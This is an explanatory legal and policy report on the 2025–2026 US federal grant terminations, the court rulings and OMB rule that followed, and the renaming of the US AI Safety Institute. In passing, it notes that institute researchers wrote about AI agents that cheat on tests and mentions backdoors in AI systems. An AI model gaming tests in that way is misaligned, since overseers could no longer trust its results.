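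The government replied that "the" might modify only "program goals", so "agency priorities" could include new ones. It also made a good point about the neighbouring provision on partly abandoned projects, where OMB had written "the purposes for which the Federal award was made". OMB evidently knew how to tie a test to the date of the award when it wanted to. Talwani acknowledged that this gave the government some support.

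On the government's reading, an agency can end a grant by changing its priorities. It would then hardly need the other grounds for termination. It would not have to seek a recipient's consent, because it could decide that funding this recipient was no longer a priority. A recipient that had kept to its terms would also have less protection than one that had broken them, because an agency must consider whether extra conditions would solve the problem before ending a grant for a breach.

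The rules also require an agency to design a programme with clear goals before it invites applications, and to list its "funding priorities or focus areas" in the call for applications. Talwani reasoned that these requirements would be pointless if the agency could replace its priorities at any time. The government objected that courts would have to work out when each new priority "sprang into existence". She answered that they would only have to read the call. This is probably her most persuasive argument, since it gives both sides a document to check.

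When OMB proposed the clause in 2020, many commenters feared that agencies would use it to end awards arbitrarily. OMB replied that the clause as written did not allow this. It said an agency could use the clause, for example, if new evidence showed that an award's objective was ineffective at achieving the programme's goals, or raised serious doubts about whether the objective was feasible. In both examples, the agency learns something about the project, and its own aims stay the same.

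The 2024 revision is less helpful to the states. OMB first proposed to delete the clause, and one commenter welcomed this because it would stop agencies from ending successful projects when their priorities shifted. OMB then kept the clause and did not answer the comment directly. Talwani stressed that OMB insisted on clear notice in the award terms, but the comment suggests that some people in the field already believed, as the government now does, that the clause let agencies end grants when their priorities changed.

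Under the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman*, a state must be able to know what conditions it is accepting when it takes federal money. The government argued that the termination clause could not surprise any state because it was printed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Talwani thought that knowing about the clause was not enough if the agency could later change the goals it measured the grant against. She added that her reading left the President free to set any priorities he liked for new grants.

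On 17 July 2026 she declared that neither the 2020 nor the 2024 version lets an agency terminate an award because of goals or priorities it identified afterwards. The administration later asked her to suspend the judgment while it appealed to the First Circuit, where it predicted it would win (Law360, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*). She refused on 3 November and criticised the government for deliberately slowing the case (Law360, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*). Her declaration stands unless the First Circuit suspends or reverses it.

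### What a private nonprofit can do with the ruling

The ruling did not reinstate any terminated grants or strike down the clause. Talwani also left two alternative claims undecided in July, including a request to set aside the agencies' decisions to adopt their interpretation of the clause. A nonprofit that lost its grant in 2025 can cite her reasoning in a separate claim for money, but the declaration gives it no direct relief.

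The ruling's effect on a nonprofit whose grant is still running is less clear. Under the statute that allows declarations, a court may declare the rights of "any interested party seeking such declaration", and no private nonprofit was a party to this case. The lawyers Hontos, Gillespie and Ashley (2026) suggest in *Court Declares Unlawful Federal Grant Terminations* that the decision "arguably protects all parties and non-parties". They note that the relief comes under the APA, which may give it a wider reach than the Supreme Court now allows for injunctions. Still, Talwani did not order the agencies to do anything for recipients who hadn't sued, and other district judges are free to disagree with her, so a nonprofit will probably need its own lawsuit.

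In that lawsuit it could reuse most of the states' case, because the clause's wording, neighbouring provisions and history are the same for every recipient. The constitutional argument would be harder to reuse, because *Pennhurst* concerns what Congress may demand of states. But a private plaintiff could probably do without that argument, since Talwani used it to support a reading she had already reached on other grounds.

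Some nonprofits may benefit indirectly, through subawards from state universities. The states' evidence included grants to two such universities, the University of Arizona and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. If NSF ended a grant to either one because of new priorities, it would be acting against a declaration that the state had won, so a nonprofit with a subaward under that grant would share in the protection. A subaward from a private university such as Stanford or MIT would not carry this protection, even though both universities are in states that sued.

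The ruling also leaves agencies with other ways to stop paying. They can still terminate a grant if the recipient breaks its terms, refuse to renew it, or write different priorities into the next call for proposals. In the three-year example, NSF might leave the award in place and cut the last $300,000 instalment under its separate rules for continuing grants. Talwani's declaration covers terminations, and she did not discuss instalments.

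Hontos and colleagues advise recipients to keep the original call, the award terms, the approved scope of work and their correspondence with the agency, since these may show which priorities applied at the start. Under Talwani's reading, the wording of the call matters a great deal, because a grantee can hold the agency to a specific aim such as "methods to detect deception in AI systems" but has almost nothing to hold it to if the call was for "research in the national interest." *Court Ruling Limits Agencies' Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities* (2026), by Feldesman, a law firm that advises grantees, recommends promptly examining any termination notice for administrative and judicial remedies.

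### Executive Order 14332

On 7 August 2025, six weeks after the states sued, Trump signed Executive Order 14332 to put the disputed power into the grants themselves (Federal Register, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, 2025). He told OMB to rewrite the Uniform Guidance so that all discretionary grants, with some exceptions, would permit termination for convenience. Discretionary grants are those for which the agency chooses the recipients, as it does for research.

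Agencies had 30 days to report whether their standard terms already permitted this, and about what share of their grant money carried such terms. They then had to revise existing grants as far as the law allowed, and include the new terms in every future grant and amendment. Where practicable, new agreements must also bar recipients from drawing down general grant funds for a specific project without the agency's approval, and require a written explanation for each withdrawal.

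The law firm Crowell, in *Grant Slam* (2025), saw the order as an effective concession that most existing agreements did not allow terminations of this kind. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Trump told agencies to revise their terms "or clarify that such termination is permitted", which could mean the power already existed. But he also asked them to check for termination for convenience and for the agency-priorities clause separately, which would be odd if they were the same thing.

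The political appointees who review grants under the order must use their "independent judgment" and may not "routinely defer" to peer reviewers. They must also review existing awards every year for progress and for consistency with agency priorities. These reviews make termination for convenience easier to use, because the appointees must now look for grants that no longer fit. David Skorton, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, said the order "opens the door for politics to override science", according to Thompson Grants' *Stakeholders Balk at Termination, Award Section Directives in EO*.

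Some of the other instructions might help a small AI safety nonprofit. Appointees should spread awards over "a broad range of recipients" instead of "a select group of repeat players". They should also prefer institutions with lower overhead rates when proposals are otherwise equal, and a small research group may well have a lower rate than a large university.

### OMB's proposed rule

OMB and 41 other departments and agencies, including NSF and Commerce, published a draft of the new rules on 29 May 2026. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would let an agency end an award whenever it decided that termination was in its own interest. This would include awards that no longer served the agency's goals, its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". OMB's 2020 and 2024 versions did not specify the date at which goals and priorities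 should be judged.

Agencies would have to put this power into almost every discretionary grant. The main exceptions are money that a statute entitles the recipient to, such as block grants and disaster relief, and certain Commerce Department awards under laws such as the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. An ordinary NSF grant for AI safety research would not be exempt. Agencies would also gain an explicit power to suspend awards. NSF lacked that power when it suspended UCLA's grants in 2025, and a court treated the suspensions as terminations.

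The agency would have to give the recipient a short statement of reasons that does more than cite the rule. OMB describes this requirement as "not an exceptionally high bar". An agency could say that the money would do more good in another project, so even a successful grantee could lose its funding. The agency would not have to offer a hearing, because in OMB's view recipients are generally not in the best position to give evidence about an agency's priorities. The existing rules don't require hearings for such terminations either. The agency would not record the termination in the federal database of recipients' failures to comply.

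**OMB's reasons.** OMB accuses the previous administration of using grants to promote a "woke" agenda. It cites Senator Cruz's finding that 27% of new NSF grants in 2024 went to DEI and other "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. The keyword problems with his list make that figure a weak measure of what the research was about. OMB also repeats a White House complaint that federal grants paid for AI-powered tools to censor social media.

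Independently of this, OMB argues more generally that circumstances change during a grant, voters elect new leaders, and taxpayers should not have to keep funding work the government no longer considers the best use of their money. It reasons that if Congress lets an agency choose which projects to fund, the agency can also reconsider its choice unless a statute forbids it. OMB considered stricter screening and closer monitoring but concluded that agencies would still need a way to end awards early.

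OMB also compares grants with contracts, which the government has long been able to terminate for convenience. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a grantee would take on a contractor's risk with weaker rights to compensation. After a termination for convenience, a contractor can recover the cost of completed work and reasonable termination expenses. A grantee would receive its allowable costs up to the termination date, but it could submit only a brief statement about later costs, and the agency would have discretion over many of them.

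OMB has a stronger case on fair notice. Agencies would state the power clearly in each award, so recipients could plan for it or decline the money. OMB writes that a recipient caught unawares could blame only its own failure to read the rules or the award. Talwani ruled seven weeks after the proposal appeared, but her reasoning gives little protection against it because she relied on the current wording and on grantees' lack of warning that priorities could change. The new rule would alter both. Hontos and colleagues expect that it could limit her decision to grants under the old rules.

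Critics of the proposal object most to political control. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) warns that the rule would politicise both the choice of recipients and the cancellation of grants. Scientists also have practical worries, and the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* lists weaker peer review, limits on collaboration and barriers to attending conferences. Under the draft, recipients could charge conference and publication costs to a grant only with the agency's approval or, for publication, where a statute requires it. This would be a nuisance in AI research, where conferences are a main route to publication.

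Two less prominent provisions could affect AI safety nonprofits that join public debate. OMB would forbid recipients to spend grant money on issue advocacy unrelated to the award. A university that passes grant money to other organisations would also have to ensure that they do nothing that could significantly damage the reputation of the university, the agency or the federal government. If one did, the university would have to consult the agency about termination. This might apply to a nonprofit that published embarrassing test results for an AI system used by the government.

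The rule also has a drawback for the administration's supporters, since it would let the next President cite a change of priorities alone to end grants that this one had chosen. Talwani's reading would protect those grants too.

### The block in Congress

OMB planned to finish the rule by 1 October 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House had passed a stopgap funding bill that did not mention the rule. On 2 August, Senate negotiators from both parties announced a version that blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). A coalition of 105 national organisations lobbied House appropriators at the end of August, according to Nonprofit Brief. The House accepted the Senate's version the next day, and Trump signed it on 2 September.

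The block only stops OMB from finalising the rule, according to HFMA's *OMB federal grant rule delayed as Congress passes continuing resolution*. Agencies can still try to add termination for convenience to their own award terms under Executive Order 14332, as NASA did. Senators also left out a limit on "pocket rescissions", in which a President holds back money until so late in the financial year that it expires. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington, regretted the omission.

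NSF had been preparing to adopt similar rules early, through its draft guide for applicants, but in November it dropped the plan for now (van Deelen, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, 2026). On 18 November the American Institute of Biological Sciences called on scientists to write to their members of Congress (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that the administration's poor results in the November midterm elections give Congress an opportunity to restrain it (*Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills*, 2026).

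In early December, none of the proposed funding bills would have extended the block, according to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Even if Congress passed full budgets on time, OMB could finish the rule unless the new law forbade it. Congress has little time to act. It was due to adjourn a week after the 11 December deadline, and in early September had not completed any of the 12 annual spending bills, according to APPA, an association of public power utilities.

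### A grantee's position under each version

The table compares the clause as agencies applied it in 2025, the same clause as Talwani reads it, and OMB's draft.

| | Agencies' reading | Talwani's reading | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities that count | Those on the day of termination | Those known before the award | Those on the day of termination |
| Is a change of policy enough? | Yes | No | Yes |
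| What the agency would have to explain | Often little more than that the award no longer fits | Why the award no longer serves its original goals | Briefly, why termination is in the agency's interest |
| Best evidence for the grantee | A statute that requires the funding, or award terms without the clause | The original call and award documents | A statute that limits the agency's discretion |
| Who is affected | Recipients whose award terms include the clause | The states that sued, and perhaps others | Recipients of new or amended discretionary awards, if OMB finishes the rule |

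The nonprofit with the December 2024 grant is due its last $300,000 in the month when the block may end. Under Talwani's reading, the priorities in the original call protect the grant, although she decided this only for the states. But the last instalment comes with NSF's latest terms. If those included termination for convenience, the nonprofit would accept it by taking the money, and NSF could argue that the new term overrides the old protection. To avoid that argument, the nonprofit would have to refuse the instalment, which is a third of its grant.

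## Can a grantee whose award was terminated get the money back?

A grantee can normally recover what it had spent by the termination date, but it will probably lose the rest of the grant unless a court intervenes. By the end of August 2025, NSF had restored about a fifth of the awards it had cancelled or suspended that year, mostly because researchers at the University of California (UC) had sued. Few grantees elsewhere had got anything back, and a Supreme Court order that month made quick reinstatement harder to win.

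### Settling the accounts

NSF reimburses allowable costs through the termination date. Under NSF's guidance, the grantee has 30 days to send a ledger of its expenses, and the total must match the payment it requests. NSF staff review the ledger and then unlock a final payment. They make no adjustments after that, whereas grantees normally have time to correct their accounts. If a supplier's invoice arrives late, the grantee has to pay it from other funds.

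The guidance is inconsistent about project reports. One answer waives the annual and final reports for terminated awards, but another instructs grantees to include the estimated cost of submitting them within 120 days.

Suppose NSF had terminated the $900,000 grant from the earlier example on 18 April 2025, when the nonprofit had spent $110,000. The nonprofit could claim any of the $110,000 that NSF had not yet paid. It would lose the other $190,000 of its first instalment and any chance of receiving the remaining $600,000. NSF would decide whether to cover salaries during the staff's notice period.

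NSF refused to hear appeals against these terminations and ruled out alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation, which left grantees with only the courts. One of the organisations in the physics teachers' lawsuit appealed to NSF anyway. NSF rejected the appeal in the summer of 2025, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

### Two courts with different powers

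No one can sue the US government unless Congress has consented. Two statutes that give this consent matter here, and claims under them go to different courts.

The APA lets people challenge an agency's decisions in an ordinary federal district court. They can ask the judge to cancel a decision, but not to award damages. If the case looks strong and the harm urgent, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which in a grant case can mean ordering the agency to restore the funding while the lawsuit continues. Getting an injunction can take as little as a few weeks.

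The Tucker Act sends claims based on a contract with the government to the Court of Federal Claims, which generally can award only money. District courts can also hear contract claims of up to $10,000, too little to help most grantees. The APA does not apply where another statute implicitly forbids the remedy, and judges read the Tucker Act as forbidding injunctions in contract cases. A grantee therefore cannot get a quick order by presenting a contract claim as an APA claim.

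The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, tells the two apart by asking where the claimed right comes from and what kind of remedy the plaintiff wants. A claim based on a statute or the Constitution can go to a district court, but one based on the grant agreement belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. Terminations are hard to classify because the grantee says the agency broke the law by acting arbitrarily, but wants the money promised in the agreement.

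A grantee sent to the Court of Federal Claims will wait longer and may recover less. Most NSF grants reimburse costs, so a nonprofit that has laid off its researchers has few new costs to claim. The government could then argue that it owes little beyond the expense of closing the project. Even a full award of damages would come too late to keep the team together.

### The Supreme Court's two orders

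The Supreme Court first took the government's side on this question on 4 April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*. Eight states had sued over cancelled grants for teacher training, and a district judge had temporarily restored the money. WYSU's *Supreme Court sides with administration over Education Department grants* (2025) reported that the justices voted five to four to let the administration keep $65 million frozen. The majority thought the district judge probably lacked the power to issue the order under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because it enforced a contractual obligation to pay. It also reasoned that the states could afford to keep the programmes running and recover the money later if they won, which few small nonprofits could do.

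Chief Justice John Roberts and the three liberal justices disagreed with the majority. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court was deciding a difficult question hastily, with limited argument, and that the government had not defended the cancellations as lawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson saw no emergency that justified intervening so early.

The second case, *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, concerned medical research. In June 2025 a district judge in Massachusetts ruled that NIH's directives against disfavoured subjects were "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered the agency to restore many of the grants it had cut under them (Waldman (2025), in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). On 21 August the Supreme Court lifted the part of his order that restored $783 million in grants but left his block on the directives in place, according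 to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Both votes were five to four, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote in each. Four justices would have sided with the government on everything, while Roberts and the three liberals would have left the whole order in place. Barrett reasoned that a district court can hear a challenge to an agency's guidance because it is a challenge to a policy, but that a challenge to a termination is a claim for money under a grant. A grantee may therefore need two lawsuits, one in a district court to overturn the policy and one in the Court of Federal Claims to get paid.

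Roberts answered that NIH had ended the grants because of the directives, so a judge who could cancel the directives could also cancel the terminations. Jackson added that neither court could now give a grantee everything it needed, and that research could collapse while the lawsuits went on. The majority worried that the government would probably never recover money it paid out, since the plaintiffs had not promised to return it if they lost. For a small nonprofit, the dissenters have the stronger argument, because the government can absorb the loss of a few grants, but the nonprofit may not survive long enough to collect its damages.

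Winning against a policy can also take a long time. In September 2026, 17 months after the Supreme Court's first order, a federal judge cancelled an Education Department directive and ruled that the department had unlawfully cut hundreds of millions of dollars for teacher training (Merod 2026, *Judge vacates anti-DEI directive that led to teacher training grant cuts*).

### Thakur v. Trump

Six UC researchers sued on 4 June 2025, on behalf of colleagues across the university who had lost grants from NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the NEH. The lead plaintiff, Neeta Thakur, is a physician at UC San Francisco. On 23 June, Judge Rita Lin ordered the three agencies to restore the grants.

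Lin put the researchers into two overlapping groups. The first group had lost their grants by form letter, with no explanation specific to the project. She found that these terminations were probably arbitrary, which is unlawful under the APA. The second group had lost their grants because of the President's orders against DEI. She found that the agencies had probably violated these researchers' First Amendment right to free speech, and had also gone against instructions from Congress.

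The Ninth Circuit refused to suspend her order on 21 August, a few hours before the Supreme Court issued its NIH decision. The government then asked the appeals judges to reconsider, and in December they suspended the part of the order that rested on the form letters. The suspension affected only some EPA and NEH grants, according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a timeline by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the law firms representing the researchers. NSF had not joined the other two agencies' request, so its restored awards were safe for the time being.

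In its full decision on 26 May 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed the injunction for the form-letter group because the NIH plaintiffs had made almost the same claim and asked for the same remedy. The researchers pointed out that their grant agreements were between the government and the university, so they had no contract of their own to enforce. Lin had accepted a similar argument when she extended her protection to grants from NIH and the Departments of Defense and Transportation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025)). The appeals judges rejected the researchers' argument, noting that some of the NIH plaintiffs had not been parties to their grants either.

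This could leave some people with no court to sue in. Judge Morgan Christen wrote separately that the researchers' lack of a contract might also keep them out of the Court of Federal Claims, and that the APA does not guarantee everyone a federal court. A nonprofit with its own NSF grant has an agreement to sue on, but one with a subaward from a university probably does not, because its agreement is with the university. It may have to depend on the university to sue.

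The appeals judges kept the injunction for the DEI group on free speech grounds. They accepted that the government may choose which activities to subsidise and may close a whole programme, but said it may not keep a programme going and remove individual grantees because it dislikes their views. They treated DEI and environmental justice as "inherently directional" terms that express a point of view, and noted that the government had not denied ending the grants because of that point of view.

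The government's best argument was that competitive grants have to be treated differently, because nobody can choose among research proposals without judging their content. It cited *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make an arts funder consider "general standards of decency". The Ninth Circuit replied that the artists in *Finley* had challenged the standard in general, while the UC researchers alleged bias in particular decisions, a kind of claim the Supreme Court had left open. This is a fair reading of *Finley*, although the line between a subject and a viewpoint will be harder to draw in fields with less political vocabulary.

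The researchers then obtained stronger evidence. In July 2026, instead of handing over internal documents, NSF and four other funders agreed that they had selected grants to terminate that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to Farella Braun + Martel. The Energy Department similarly conceded that in October 2025 it had ended 283 grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris and spared 340 in states that voted for Trump, purely because of how the states had voted. Six months before that admission, Lin had refused to restore the Energy Department grants because the researchers did not have enough evidence.

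On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. It gave no reasons, and no justice publicly dissented (ABC News, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts*, 2026). The injunction for the DEI group therefore stands, but it is still preliminary, and both sides have asked Lin for a final judgment. The Justice Department argues that the First Amendment doesn't apply to competitively awarded grants (Law360, *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*), and it could return to the Supreme Court if it loses. Lin had a hearing scheduled for 20 October. The Energy Department claims were still undecided in late November (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026).

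The May decision also weakened the position of UCLA, where NSF had suspended grants in July 2025. Lin restored those grants because of the form letters, the part of her reasoning that the appeals court rejected. If NSF suspended the grants again, the researchers would need a different argument.

An AI safety nonprofit could probably use the free speech argument only if the agency cancelled its grant because of its views. If NSF closed its whole programme on testing AI systems and spent the money on robotics, it would be choosing what to subsidise, and the First Amendment would probably not help. The nonprofit would have a much better case if NSF kept the programme but cancelled the grants of researchers who had warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. So a grantee has a better chance of getting its grant back if the agency cancelled it because it disliked the grantee's opinions than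 if the agency cancelled it for no good reason.

### American Association of Physics Teachers v. NSF

Six organisations, including scientific societies and a trade union, sued NSF on 18 June 2025, two weeks after the UC researchers did. They challenged many of the same terminations, relying on the APA, Congress's control of spending and the right to due process, but they didn't make a free speech claim.

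On 10 September 2025, Judge Jia Cobb refused an injunction to plaintiffs challenging National Science Foundation grant terminations. She held that their Administrative Procedure Act claims about past terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. She also found that they had not shown that future terminations would do them irreparable harm, and that their constitutional claims were unlikely to succeed. *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation* (Lakhani, 2025) reported that the decision left more than 1,600 terminations in place.

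Timing probably explains part of the difference between the two cases. Lin ruled two months before the Supreme Court's NIH order and Cobb ruled three weeks after it. By the time the Ninth Circuit applied that order to Lin's injunction, NSF had been paying the UC researchers for almost a year.

In March 2026 Cobb dismissed some of the societies' claims but let others continue. According to Bloomberg Law, the surviving APA claims concern NSF's "change in priorities" in 2025, which the societies say caused both the mass terminations and a freeze on new awards. This fits Barrett's distinction, since the societies are now challenging a policy. NSF handed over its official record of the decision in June, and both sides then asked for judgment without a trial. Their last filings were due on 1 October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

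If the societies win, Cobb could cancel the new priorities and perhaps make NSF consider applications under the old ones. She probably could not order NSF to pay the terminated grants. The grantees would still have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where they would have a strong argument and could also cite Judge Talwani's ruling in *New Jersey v. OMB*.

### How much came back, and how quickly

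In late August 2025, the volunteers at Grant Witness listed 417 NSF awards as possibly reinstated, or 21% of those the agency had cancelled or suspended. The June injunction accounted for 114 of them, and most of the other 300 or so were probably UCLA's. The UCLA grants had been suspended for only about two weeks, so including them makes reinstatement look more common than it was for most grantees. By the end of June, NSF had restored about 7% of the roughly 1,700 awards it had terminated in the spring.

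| Route | NSF awards restored | Time since termination or suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to NSF | None, because NSF refused appeals | Not applicable |
| UC injunction, June 2025 | 114 | 6 to 10 weeks |
| UCLA order, August 2025 | Probably about 300 | About 2 weeks |
| Physics teachers' case | None so far | Nearly 20 months for the first awards cut |
| Court of Federal Claims | None, because it awards money instead | Not applicable |

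The share of the money recovered is harder to estimate. In August 2025, the volunteers put the lost funding at about $860 million, or about $554,000 for each award still cancelled. If the 417 restored awards had as much left on average, they were worth about $231 million, and the total at stake was about $1.1 billion. The remaining loss was $762 million in June 2026, which would mean that about 30% of the money had come back by then. This estimate is rough because the volunteers changed their method between the two dates and NSF made new cuts. Some of the money restored after August 2025 probably went to Harvard, which won its own case that September.

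Press figures for the UC case are larger because they include other agencies. Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026) gives about $324 million for NSF, NEH and EPA together. Zinshteyn's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026) gives roughly $1 billion, which probably includes the NIH, Defense and Transportation grants that Lin added later. Those grants included about 500 for health science at UCLA, according to LAist's *Federal judge orders 500 health science grants at UCLA restored*.

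### The cost of an interruption

Jedda Foreman, an environmental researcher at UC Berkeley, was the plaintiff in the UC case who had lost NSF funding. NSF cut it off in April 2025 and had to restore it by the end of June. The six plaintiffs told the court that they could not readily find other funding, and that the delay from looking for it could irreversibly damage their projects. The government did not contest this evidence. Lin found that the plaintiffs faced layoffs, interruptions to graduate programmes and possibly the complete loss of projects, and the Ninth Circuit relied on those findings when it upheld the injunction.

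When NSF reinstated awards, it gave researchers access to the unspent balance, minus anything it had already paid to settle the accounts. It kept the original end dates, so researchers didn't automatically get back the time they had lost. They could apply for an extension, but without extra money. NSF also published instructions for projects whose lead researcher had left in the meantime or that the termination had seriously delayed.

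The nonprofit in the example spends about $25,000 of its grant each month. To keep its team together for the ten weeks that the first UC grantees waited, it would need about $58,000 from other sources. The physics teachers' association, which used its own money to pay two employees after the terminations, is still waiting. To cover a wait that long, the nonprofit would have needed almost $500,000 by now. In April 2025 it could not have known which wait to plan for.

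An award can also come back and then stop again, as two of Berkeley's did in April 2026.

### Grantees left out

The June 2025 injunction covers UC researchers named in a grant application as lead researchers, investigators or project leaders (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction*). It gave no relief to a Stanford researcher who received the same form letter on the same day. The 114 restored awards went to 45 institutions, far more than UC's ten campuses, so some partners on joint projects with UC researchers seem to have benefited too. A nonprofit with its own award on such a project might have been among them.

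Judges have little freedom to help grantees who did not sue. In *Trump v. CASA*, also decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to make injunctions no broader than the plaintiffs need. The physics teachers' case is not a class action, so a win would not automatically cover every NSF grantee.

Bringing a new case takes resources that few small organisations have. Two law firms and two lawyers from Berkeley's law school represented the UC researchers in their appeal. Democracy Forward, a national legal organisation, represented the physics teachers and their allies, who filed 15 supporting statements with their first request for an injunction. A nonprofit that has lost $790,000 could easily spend much of that on lawyers, with no assurance of winning and no grant income in the meantime.

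Joining a group lawsuit is more realistic. Other researchers have proposed a class action in California that challenges NIH's terminations on free speech grounds (Law360's *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told*). A similar case against NSF could help grantees outside UC, but only if they could show that NSF had objected to their views.

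## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute lost "safety" from its name?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) on 3 June 2025. He kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and added work on foreign AI systems and foreign regulation. Its budget stayed at about $10 million a year. The larger changes came in 2026, when the institute lost two directors within three months and officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. AI safety nonprofits seem to have lost little or no money from these changes, because the institute had mainly offered them access and influence.

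| | US AISI in 2024 | The same body in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Reducing the risks of AI models | Testing and research with industry to "harness" and secure commercial AI |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | No permanent director |
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Companies with announced agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
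| Published model evaluations | American models | Chinese models |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with other safety institutes | Some joint testing with Britain, and opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |

### The months before the rename

In March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said it would focus on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it (Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*). Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. The institute did not take part in an AI summit in Paris that month, and it had been "bracing for changes" since the inauguration, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

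The institute's outside partners saw the word "safety" disappear first. When NIST set up the institute's consortium in 2023, it invited "all organizations interested in AI safety" to join. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement. The revision removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST expected members to contribute, and it asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". By June, NIST was calling the group simply "an AI R&D consortium" in *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

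On 29 May, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release left its duties largely unchanged. Five days later, Lutnick announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What Lutnick kept and what he added

Lutnick presented the change as a break with the Biden years. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But US AISI never had the power to regulate anyone. Companies chose whether to share their models with it and whether to follow its guidelines.

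The new mandate kept both of those arrangements. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead the government's unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

He also gave it several tasks that pointed abroad:

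- comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, and tracking how widely other countries' systems are used
- looking for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI
- representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

US AISI had also worked abroad, mostly with allies. In November 2024, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Lutnick's mandate made CAISI an advocate for American companies in other countries while it was also testing those companies' models. The two roles could conflict, for example if a foreign regulator justified a restriction by citing a danger that CAISI had found in an American model.

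The phrase "demonstrable risks" probably mattered more to AI safety researchers than the new name. Testers can demonstrate today whether a model helps someone write malicious software, but it is harder to demonstrate that a future system might escape human control, which is the main concern of many AI safety nonprofits. Lutnick's examples did not include that risk, though he introduced them with "such as", which did not rule it out.

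CAISI's staff kept working on related problems. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its researchers wrote about AI agents that cheat on tests, and later published advice on preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced systems.

### Money, staff and company agreements

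Congress's spending law for fiscal 2024 gave US AISI up to $10 million, and the law for fiscal 2026 gave CAISI the same. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing, also lent CAISI $10 million over two years, so Transformer puts CAISI's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million.

The British institute, UK AISI, has a much larger budget and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much. The figures differ because ABC News counted only the $10 million from Congress and Transformer included the loan. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

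Despite its small budget, CAISI took on more partners. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website without explaining why. The removal doesn't show whether the agreements ended, but two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that it was still testing leading models.

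Its work with other parts of the government grew as well. In 2024 US AISI set up a taskforce on AI and national security with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIH. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to a note NIST added to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

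### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. The Washington Post reported that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was already in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

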